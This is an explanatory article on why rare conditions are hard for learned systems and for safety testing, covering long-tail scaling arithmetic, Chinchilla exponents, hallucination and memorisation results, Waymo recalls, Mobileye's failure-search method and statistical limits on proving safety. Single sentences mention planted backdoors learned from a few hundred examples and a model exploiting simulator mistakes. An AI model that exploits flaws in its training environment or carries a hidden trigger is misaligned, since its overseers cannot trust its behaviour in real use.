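2. Nearly all the other examples push at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √T. Each push is also spread over d dimensions, and only about 1/√d of it falls in the direction that matters for the rare condition. The noise therefore grows as √(T/d).
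3. Dividing the signal by the noise gives p√(Td).
4. To learn the condition reliably, the model needs a ratio of at least about 1, which requires T to be at least about 1/(dp²).

With p = 10^-6 and d = 1,000, the requirement is 1/(10^3 × 10^-12), or 10^9 examples. After the first million examples, the signal is 1 and the noise is about 32. After a billion, both are 1,000. The condition first appears after about a million examples, on average, but the model needs a thousand times as many to learn it.

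Because p is squared, a condition that is half as common takes four times as much data. The model needs pT = 1/(dp) rare examples, so the number falls as d grows. It is 1,000 in this case, but with a million dimensions it would be one, and the noise would add nothing to the waiting time. The problem therefore arises for conditions rarer than about one in d.

### From one rare condition to a long tail

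A real system faces many rare conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common condition has probability proportional to 1/i^b. The exponent b is greater than 1, and the closer it is to 1, the heavier the tail.

Suppose that the model has learned the i most common conditions. Its remaining error, ε, is the combined probability of all the others, which is proportional to i^(1−b). The rarest condition it has learned has a probability proportional to i^(−b), which can be rewritten as ε^(b/(b−1)). Putting this into T = 1/(dp²) shows that the error falls as

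ε ∝ T^(−(b−1)/(2b))

For b = 2 the exponent is 1/4, and for b = 1.25 it is 0.1. The table shows what a model would need to reduce its remaining error to a tenth:

| | b = 2 | b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions to learn | 10 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| Probability of the rarest of them | 100 times lower | 100,000 times lower |
| Data needed if one example of each is enough | 100 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
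| Data needed with noise | 10,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

Even without noise, a heavy tail makes learning slow. If the model could learn each condition from a single example, the exponents would be 1/2 and 0.2, and the noise halves them. The shape of the distribution determines how quickly the total error falls. Liu and Feng consider the shape inessential because a single event that is rare enough already causes the difficulty. Their argument holds for one event, but not for the total error.

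### Weaknesses of the derivation

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse a network with one hidden layer, trained by a simple form of stochastic gradient descent that uses one example at a time. They conjecture that deep networks would do even worse. In their construction, 90 percent of the examples are of one common type whose label is a coin toss. Real driving has ambiguous scenes, but in many others, such as at a red light, nearly all drivers do the same thing, so those scenes add little noise once the model has learned them.

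The noise may also stop sooner than the derivation implies. The network's hidden units switch on for some inputs and stay off for others, and training on an example does not change the units that are off for it. In the ideal solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the units for rare cases stay off during common ones. Common examples can therefore disturb these units only until the network has separated rare cases from common ones.

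A further assumption is that the labels of rare cases are independent of one another, so learning one case never helps with the next. The driving model of Zheng and colleagues seemed to combine skills it had learned separately, which suggests that learning one case can help with another. A model can also learn a planted backdoor from a few hundred examples in a huge dataset, which suggests that a distinctive pattern needs far less repetition than the formula requires.

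Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's own construction does not support their claim of "fundamental information-theoretic limits". Each rare case has one fixed label, so a program that stored every example would label the case correctly after seeing it once. The limit applies to the training method rather than to the information in the data. The article also ends by directing readers to Mobileye's own way around the problem. This commercial interest doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence the article offers.

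### The exponent of the Chinchilla law

That evidence comes from language models. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, under the "Chinchilla law" error falls as a power of dataset size, with an exponent below 0.1. They calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, reducing an error rate from 10^-2 to 10^-4 would take 10^20 times as much data.

The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. Their fitted formula is

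L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The data exponent is 0.28, almost three times the figure that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give. In an older study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found an exponent close to that figure, 0.095. Their formula has no floor, although they note that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

Later fits gave values further from 0.1. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's training runs from the positions and colours of points on a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. Their own fit gives 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) obtains 0.353 from a different body of text, assuming that the exponents for data and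 parameters are equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes the near-equality of these two exponents as an empirical finding of the Chinchilla work.

| Fit | Data exponent | Floor | Data needed to divide the reducible loss by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | None | 10^21 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.69 | 10^7 times as much |
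| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 1.87 | 470,000 times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 1.82 | 290,000 times as much |

The claim of an exponent below 0.1 is correct if it describes the total loss, without subtracting the floor of 1.69. For a model with unlimited parameters, Hoffmann's formula predicts that going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers the total loss from about 2.00 to 1.85, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.03. But no amount of data could cut the total loss a hundredfold, because it can never fall below the floor. The figure of 10^20 does not follow from the Chinchilla law, whether or not the floor is subtracted.

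The figures in the last column are extrapolations, not forecasts. Hoffmann's experiments covered a hundredfold range of data, and the calculation extends the curve by at least another 290,000-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew.

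Simply collecting more miles is impractical even with the corrected exponent. For driving, the most relevant exponent is the 0.188 that Zheng and colleagues measured on recordings. With that exponent, a hundredfold improvement would take about 40 billion times the data. With Hoffmann's exponent, Waymo's 5.6 million miles would still have to increase ten-million-fold for the same improvement, which would take Tesla's fleet more than 5,000 years at 29 million miles a day.

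Slow learning from text also has other explanations. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. Their predictions closely matched training results on two text datasets, without any adjustable constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reviews theories in which a model has to learn many separate tasks whose frequencies follow a power law, and the loss therefore follows a power law too. These theories support the part of the Mobileye argument about the tail, but they do not depend on ambiguous labels.

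### Training loss is not a failure rate

The exponents in the table describe a loss, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua apply theirs to an error rate. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues average this loss over the tokens in a text.

Loss can be high even when nothing has gone wrong. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a perfect model gives each side a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69, but it can still avoid every crash. Most of the loss that remains in large language models is of this kind, and it sets the minimum loss in the scaling law.

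Average loss hides rare failures, just as average error does. If a situation occurs once in a million cases and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 22,000, the loss in that case is 10, but it adds only 0.00001 to the average.

### Rare facts and rare objects

Researchers can study rare conditions more directly by counting how often something appears in the training data and testing the model on it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for quiz questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an openly released language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more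 than 55 percent when 10,000 did, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

The document counts are crude. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. People who had the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had not learned those facts either.

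The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes why the training objective allows such gaps. When a fact is rare, a model can often get a lower loss by predicting something generic than by learning the fact. It might predict, for instance, that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. Tokenizers also tend to split rare names into many short tokens, which makes the names harder to learn as units.

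Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern for images. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five datasets of captioned pictures and tested 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency came with about the same gain in performance. The pattern held after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. But they compared different concepts instead of changing the frequency of one concept and retraining, so their evidence that frequency causes the gain is weaker than Kandpal's.

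They then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models, and among them each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.6 points on the rare concepts. The researchers emphasise how poorly all the models did, but the greater gains on rare concepts than on common ones favour scale.

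Adding another dataset from the web raises the counts of common and rare things together, so the same things stay rare. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of relevant documents per question was highly correlated across five text collections, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 for image concepts.

### Facts that appear only once

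*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connect a model's errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, to the number of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Nobody can work out such facts from other information.

If a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone mentioned only once, then a statement removed at random has a 20 percent chance of being about someone no other statement mentions. A new question from the same source is almost equivalent to the removed statement, so about 20 percent of new questions will be about people who do not appear in the training set. This way of estimating how much is unseen from what has been seen only once is called the Good–Turing estimate.

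The model has no information about the birthdays of people missing from the training data. If it always answers, it will be right about them roughly once in 365 attempts, so it will get nearly 20 percent of all questions wrong. These errors come from questions about the missing people, not the 200 people mentioned once, whose birthdays the model may have stored. The count of 200 only indicates how many people are missing.

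More data helps slowly if the frequencies have a heavy tail, because each additional batch of text mentions some people for the second time and others for the first. With a Zipf exponent of 2, ten times as many statements would reduce the share of statements about people mentioned only once from 20 to about 6 percent. With an exponent of 1.25, the share would still be nearly 13 percent.

The 20 percent is close to a minimum for a model that always answers, because the model may also get facts wrong that it has seen. Kandpal's models often got facts wrong even with 10 relevant documents. But a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know can avoid all of these errors. The argument also applies poorly to conditions that resemble one another. A person pushing a bicycle at night looks something like a person pushing one by day, but you can't infer one person's birthday from another's.

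### Memorisation and the long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) explains why it can be right for a model to memorise single examples, even though good learning is supposed to extract general rules. In Feldman's sense, a model memorises an example if it labels it correctly when the example is in the training data but probably would not without it.

Feldman assumes that the data consists of many small groups, such as photographs of one breed of dog from an unusual angle, and that the frequencies of these groups have a long tail. Many groups will have only one example in the training set. The algorithm cannot distinguish an example of a small group that will appear again from an outlier or a labelling mistake. If it ignores an example from a real group, it will fail on that group every time, whereas memorising an outlier does almost no harm because nothing like it is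 likely to recur.

Rare groups can together have a substantial effect on accuracy. Suppose that a dataset of a million images contains 100,000 that are each the only example of their group, and that each of these groups makes up on average one in two million future images. Together the groups account for 5 percent of future images, so a model that does not memorise single examples could lose up to 5 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman concludes that restrictions on memorisation, including some techniques for protecting privacy, reduce accuracy most on rare groups.

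His argument shows what the best possible algorithm would do. Kandpal's retraining experiment indicates that language models fall short of it, because deleting the few documents about a rare fact made little difference. Most large language models are trained on their data roughly once. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that repeating it might help them retain rare facts, though the training data would then be less varied.

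### Do these results hold for current models?

The general link between frequency and accuracy has the best support. It appeared in several families of language and image models, and it is consistent with the gains for Telugu that Wang and colleagues reported. But outsiders cannot repeat Kandpal and colleagues' measurement on the leading models because the developers do not publish the training text. Kandpal and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3, so they estimated its document counts from a different dataset.

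The accuracy figures are out of date because the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens at most, about a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3 used. Their best-known forecast was that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare questions, although their introduction gives 10^15. The forecast extrapolates from models that differed in size but shared one training corpus, so it does not apply to models that grew in both data and size. It also does not apply to systems that look up facts while answering. When Kandpal and colleagues gave their models the relevant Wikipedia paragraph, the models no longer did worse on rare questions.

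The calculation from single mentions applies to models of any age or size, but only if they answer from memory and never decline. Giving a model the relevant information does not solve every problem with rare cases. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which openly available language models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases, even though the prompt described the patient's relevant symptoms.

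## What can be done when a rare condition yields too little data?

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. By then, the fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, according to Waymo (2026). The company recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that could operate driverless. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads.

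Waymo first restricted where its cars could go, without changing how they drove. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from high-speed roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

A second recall concerned closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into active construction lanes. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.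 By 29 June it had installed an update that addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

The problem recurred in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame and California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then filed another recall for closed lanes, which covered 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

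These cases show that a fleet can drive a very long way and still have a failure that repeats whenever certain conditions arise. Seven cars running the same software made the same kind of mistake in one region on one day, which is hard to explain as bad luck. The cases do not prove that additional miles are useless, since most miles contain no flood or freeway closure from which a car could learn.

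### Searching for failures that repeat

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, propose training directly against failures of this kind. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their objective is

min_θ max_s E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model f, and ℓ is its loss on an input x with the correct output y. A scenario s is anything that can be put into words, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, and G(s) is a source of many variations on it. Under this formula, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on the scenario where that average is highest.

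Suppose a car misses partly hidden pedestrians 40 percent of the time, and such pedestrians appear in one scene in 100,000. These misses add only 0.0004 percentage points to the average error, but under the scenario objective the 40 percent counts in full.

An older method called boosting also concentrates on failures, but it targets the single worst example. This makes it fragile, because the worst example in a large dataset is often mislabeled. Averaging over many variations of a scenario makes one bad label matter much less.

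Mobileye puts the idea into practice with Meteor, a software agent that searches millions of hours of driving recordings. A model that interprets both images and text has already described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for properties such as visibility and rarity. Meteor then works through a loop:

1. It examines the driving model's failures and proposes a cause. In one of Mobileye's examples, the hypothesis is that the model relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together, and so underrates a person when bulky clothing or another object hides some of them.
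2. It turns the hypothesis into searches, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and retrieves the most informative matches. If there are too few, a generative model can produce more.
3. It runs the driving model on these examples. If the loss is significantly worse than average, the failure is reproducible and Meteor accepts the hypothesis.
4. It adds the examples to the training data, and the driving model learns from them before the next search.

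The third step separates systematic weaknesses from "black swan" events. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) uses this term for combinations of conditions so unlikely to recur that training for them is unrealistic.

Both articles come from the company that sells the technology, and neither reports an error rate before and after retraining. Zheng and colleagues provide independent support for the last step, since adding examples of one scenario where their model was weak reduced its error there. But they measured this on recordings, and because they chose the scenario themselves, their result doesn't show whether an automated agent finds the right ones.

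Evidence from the road is less encouraging about targeted fixes in general. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. Waymo may not have used anything like Mobileye's method, but the case is a reason to test a fix on examples that weren't used to make it.

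The objective has several weaknesses. Mobileye treats a reproducible error as a scenario that its agent can name, so the search will miss any failure that the agent cannot describe. The search also starts from failures in the training data, so a condition has to appear there at least once. A formula that selects only the worst scenario ignores how often scenarios occur and how much harm they cause. An aeroplane on the road, one of Mobileye's examples, could take priority over a partly hidden pedestrian, even though the pedestrian is far more common. If the worst scenario is one that no driver could handle, such as fog too dense to see through, training could keep focusing on it with little improvement.

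To avoid some of this, the National Academies committee suggests that developers divide a task into scenarios, estimate how severe the harm could be in each, and train the system to keep the product of harm and probability below a tolerated level, even if some scenarios become more frequent. The committee warns that a single model built to withstand every such change may become extremely conservative and perform poorly. For example, a car could reduce its worst-case error by braking for every object it detects.

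### Simulated and generated data

When recordings contain too few examples, a developer can generate more. In February 2026 Waymo introduced its World Model, which generates realistic driving scenes for simulation. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to also produce three-dimensional laser scanner data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* lists elephants, tornadoes and flooded streets among the scenes it can create. One demonstration starts with a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, then switches to generated sensor data as the Waymo car takes evasive action.

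The main advantage of synthetic scenes is control over frequency. A developer can include a condition that arises once in a million miles in one training scene in a hundred, which removes most of the waiting time and much of the noise that makes rare conditions hard to learn. Mobileye's scenario generator, Genario, can also vary the light, the weather and the position of the obstacle in a known failure.

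Waymo's simulator could already generate flooded streets two months before one of its cars drove on through a real flood. It is unclear whether the company had used such scenes to train or test the car's response. For simulated floods to help, someone also has to decide at what depth the car should stop, and the water has to look and behave enough like real water for the results to apply on real roads.

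Simulated images can have artefacts that real cameras do not produce. Simulated drivers may give way more readily than real ones, so that a car learns to merge too aggressively. The simulated physics may also be wrong, for example in how far a car slides on a wet road. A model that learns by trial and error in a simulator can exploit such mistakes, because the simulator rewards behaviour that would fail in reality. Developers therefore need real examples of the rare condition for testing, even if they can generate all the examples for training.

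Generating too many examples of a rare condition can also make a system overreact to it. If one in a hundred training scenes shows a flood, a self-driving car may begin stopping for puddles. The generated data therefore has to include harmless scenes that look dangerous, and nobody can be sure of having thought of all of them.

Rare conditions can also disappear from the data when generated data replaces real data over several rounds. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a condition, and that a generator which has learned this frequency exactly produces 10,000 images. The chance that none of them shows the condition is again 37 percent. If none does, a model trained only on those images cannot learn about the condition, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output. If each new generator exactly reproduces the frequencies in its own training data, the chance that the condition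 has disappeared rises to 73 percent after five rounds and 84 percent after ten. Common conditions survive, so average quality can look fine while rare ones are disappearing.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse. It found that models trained repeatedly on the output of their predecessors first lose the rare parts of the original distribution and later produce output that barely resembles it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this result depends on discarding the earlier data. When they kept the original data and added generated data to it, the models did not collapse.

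The reply fits driving better, since Mobileye says it wants generated scenes to extend real recordings, not replace them. Its developers also request rare scenarios deliberately instead of sampling the generator's typical output. A narrower form of the same risk remains, because ten thousand generated floods may all be variations on the few that the generator learned from. They would then add less variety than one would expect from their number.

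### Building structure into the system

A developer can also reduce the number of examples needed by building the system from parts with known purposes. In an end-to-end driving system, a single network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. A modular system has separate parts that detect vehicles, find lanes and plan the path. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) argues that the end-to-end design can require exponentially more examples than the modular one.

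They begin with how much data it takes to check a system as a single unit. Suppose the system should fail at most once in a billion cases but actually fails twice as often. A tester would wait 500 million cases on average for the first failure, and could not tell the two rates apart with far fewer. They expect training such a system to take several orders of magnitude more data than checking it.

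Now suppose that a car hits another vehicle only if three things happen together: the vehicle is in a dangerous position, the camera-based detector misses it and the radar-based detector misses it. If the events are nearly independent, then

P(collision) ≤ c³ × P(dangerous position) × P(camera miss) × P(radar miss)

The factor c allows for a little dependence by letting each event be up to c times as likely when the earlier ones have happened as it is in general. If each of the three events has a probability of one in a thousand and c is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 in a billion. By their formula, about 16,000 examples containing none of the three events would be enough to establish these probabilities with 95 percent confidence. With a fixed number of examples, each further independent safeguard multiplies the bound by another small number, so the bound shrinks exponentially with the number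 of safeguards.

The argument depends almost entirely on c being small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reasonably expect this because vehicles in a dangerous position are close and therefore easy to detect, while unusual vehicles are more often seen at the roadside. But one awkward object can make several parts fail at once. If an overturned lorry lies directly ahead in one case in a million, and neither detector recognises it as a vehicle, the collision rate is at least one in a million, about 750 times the bound. A sample of 16,000 would very probably contain no such lorry.

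Checking that the two sensors fail independently also requires rare data. To find out whether the radar is more likely to miss a dangerous vehicle when the camera has missed it, a tester needs cases where the camera missed a dangerous vehicle. If those occur about once in a million examples, collecting a few thousand takes several billion examples. Assuming independence saves data only to the extent that engineers have another reason to believe it, such as the sensors working on different physical principles.

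The proof also excludes failures that occur when every part works as designed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tyre explosion as an example and assume that such events are very rare. A flooded road can cause the same kind of failure if nobody has built a part to deal with it, and so can much of the long tail of rare conditions.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company combines large learned models with a separate onboard safety system. The safety system checks every path the models propose against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that would break a limit or risk a collision. Such a check needs fewer examples than driving does, because a rule against hitting solid objects applies even in situations that were never recorded.

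A validation layer can enforce a rule only if it has the relevant facts. A closed freeway lane is flat, wide and often empty, so a path along it breaks no physical limit. Without data showing that cones have closed the lane, the layer has no basis for rejecting the path. Waymo's layer is itself partly learned, and the company does not give a figure for how often the layer catches the main system's mistakes.

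Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), where he says that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Waymo accepts much of this for the driving itself. It says that the many specialised modules of its early years became unmaintainable, and that a few large models let the data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. A module that sorts everything into cars, cyclists and pedestrians discards information about anything that does not fit, and later modules cannot recover it.

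Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua agree that scaling is necessary but deny that it is sufficient when errors must be extremely rare. Sutton's examples, which include chess and speech recognition, concern how well a system performs, and people in those fields can safely find out by trying. The 2016 argument is mostly about how to know whether a system is good enough. A developer could therefore accept Sutton's lesson for the model that drives and still want a simpler, separate check on what it does.

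### Borrowing from related conditions

For many medical conditions, no search or simulator can supply enough cases. A hospital may have seen five patients with a genetic disease, far too few to train a diagnostic model from scratch. But most signs of a rare disease also occur in common ones, so a model can learn to recognise seizures, an enlarged liver or an unusual gait from thousands of other patients. The rare disease is then a new combination of familiar signs. The model can learn that combination from a few patients, or from none if a textbook already describes it.

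Waymo's simulator relies on the same principle. Genie 3 provides general knowledge of what the world looks like, and Waymo adds the sensor data specific to its cars.

The usefulness of a borrowed model depends on where doctors use it. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100,000, and a model detects 90 percent of those who have it but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million people, it would detect nine of the ten who have the disease and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Among 10,000 people at a specialist clinic where one in a hundred has the disease, it would detect 90 of the 100 who have it and raise 99 false alarms. The model would be useless for screening the public, but it could help a specialist decide which genetic test to order first.

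General medical knowledge does not guarantee that a model will recognize rare diseases. The language models in the study cited by Badhe and colleagues missed most of them, possibly because a model trained on many cases of common diseases treats an unusual sign as a variation on one of those diseases. Knowledge borrowed from other diseases also cannot include a sign that occurs in none of them.

A rare condition also leaves few patients for testing a model. If a model correctly diagnoses all five of a hospital's patients with the condition, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Hospitals can pool their cases to narrow this range, but differences between their scanners and records then become another source of error.

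### Recognising the unfamiliar and stopping

If a system cannot learn a rare condition, it might still detect that it is in one. Novelty detection means deciding whether an input differs too much from the training data for the model's output to be trustworthy. A simple detector converts each scene into a list of numbers, measures its distance to the nearest training scenes and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. The car can then slow down, stop or ask a person for help.

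The threshold for flagging a situation as new is hard to set because new situations are rare. Suppose a detector makes one decision per second and raises a false alarm in one ordinary second in a thousand, while something new appears once in a million seconds, or about every 278 hours. Even if the detector never missed a new situation, it would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real one, or between three and four an hour. Passengers would not tolerate a car that stopped that often. If the developers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector will miss some new situations.

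Training a better detector on examples of novelty is difficult because, as the National Academies committee explains, designers cannot easily anticipate how something new will enter the system's environment. If they collect pictures of elephants and fallen mattresses, the detector may learn to recognise those objects rather than novelty in general. Holding back some kinds of object for testing helps only a little, because the designers thought of those too. The committee calls this a key challenge for systems that work in open environments, and wants public datasets on which researchers could compare detectors.

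Another approach is to estimate the model's uncertainty. With conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one, say, 99 percent of the time. A large set indicates that the classifier is uncertain. However, the developer has to calibrate the method on data similar to what the classifier will encounter in use, and a new condition violates that requirement. The 99 percent is also an average, so the guarantee can hold even if the set omits the right label in every scene of one rare kind.

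Recognizing a rare condition helps only if the system then takes the right action. In the April flood, the car had detected water that might be impassable but had no rule that made it stop, so a better novelty detector would have added little. Another of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but failed to stay stopped when something briefly hid the officer from view.

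As an interim remedy for floods, Waymo used weather information to close certain roads to its fleet. This required no training examples of floods because it did not rely on the cars to recognize them. It reduces service somewhat, and it works only for hazards that someone can predict from information outside the car, such as a flood after heavy rain but not one from a burst water main.

Handing over to a person also has limits. Waymo's construction-zone remedy made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a closed lane, but two of Tesla's robotaxi crashes in Austin happened while a remote operator was driving. Stopping can also create a hazard, particularly on a freeway. According to CBS News, Waymo cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Such an unusual event affects many cars at once, so a fallback that is safe for one car can block the streets when a whole fleet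 uses it.

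## How much data does it take to show that a system is safe?

Measuring how well a system works requires test data that was not used to train it, because a system may handle the examples it learned from and fail on new ones.

The amount of test data a system needs depends mainly on the failure rate the developer wants to demonstrate and how confident they want to be, while the amount of training data depends on the model and how hard the task is to learn. A developer can use failures found in testing to train the next version, but that version needs its own tests.

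### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, and the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p with 95 percent confidence, a statistician looks for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

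p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is probably below one in a thousand. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule sets the limit too high for very small samples. For the hospital whose model correctly diagnosed all five patients, it gives a limit of 60 percent on the rate of missed diagnoses, while the exact limit is 45 percent.

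A developer can still support a safety claim after a failure during testing, but it takes more tests. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two, so a developer who has seen two failures needs about twice as many tests to support the same claim as one who has seen none.

### The RAND calculation

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes reported to the police, because those are much more common.

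Driving 275 million miles without a death is a hard test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass 5 percent of the time, a fleet with half the human death rate 22 percent, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate 74 percent. To recognise a fleet that is only somewhat safer than people, a tester has to allow some deaths and compare the rates, which takes far more driving. The last column of the table assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

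| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20 percent below the human rate, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years |

Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer fleet about 96. Counts of that size typically vary by about 10 by chance, so with much less driving the difference would be hard to distinguish from luck. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to demonstrate. By the same formula, showing that a fleet has half the human death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles.

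### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need 342 years to accumulate that many hours.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone could not establish such a rate. One of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also examined a common workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would also take an impractical amount of testing. The same would be true of confirming that a car's camera and radar fail independently.

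Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). It therefore has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 10,000 failure-free hours, more than a year of continuous testing, the chance of a failure during a ten-hour flight would still be about one in a thousand, whereas the target of 10^-9 per hour allows one in a hundred million.

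Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, prove that if a failure has a probability p of less than 0.1 in each trial, then 1/p independent trials will contain no failure with a probability of at least e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. The proof raises both sides of the inequality 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p) to the power 1/p. For small p the actual probability is close to 37 percent. An unsafe car therefore has a good chance of completing 1/p trials without a failure, which is the same result a car that never crashes would produce.

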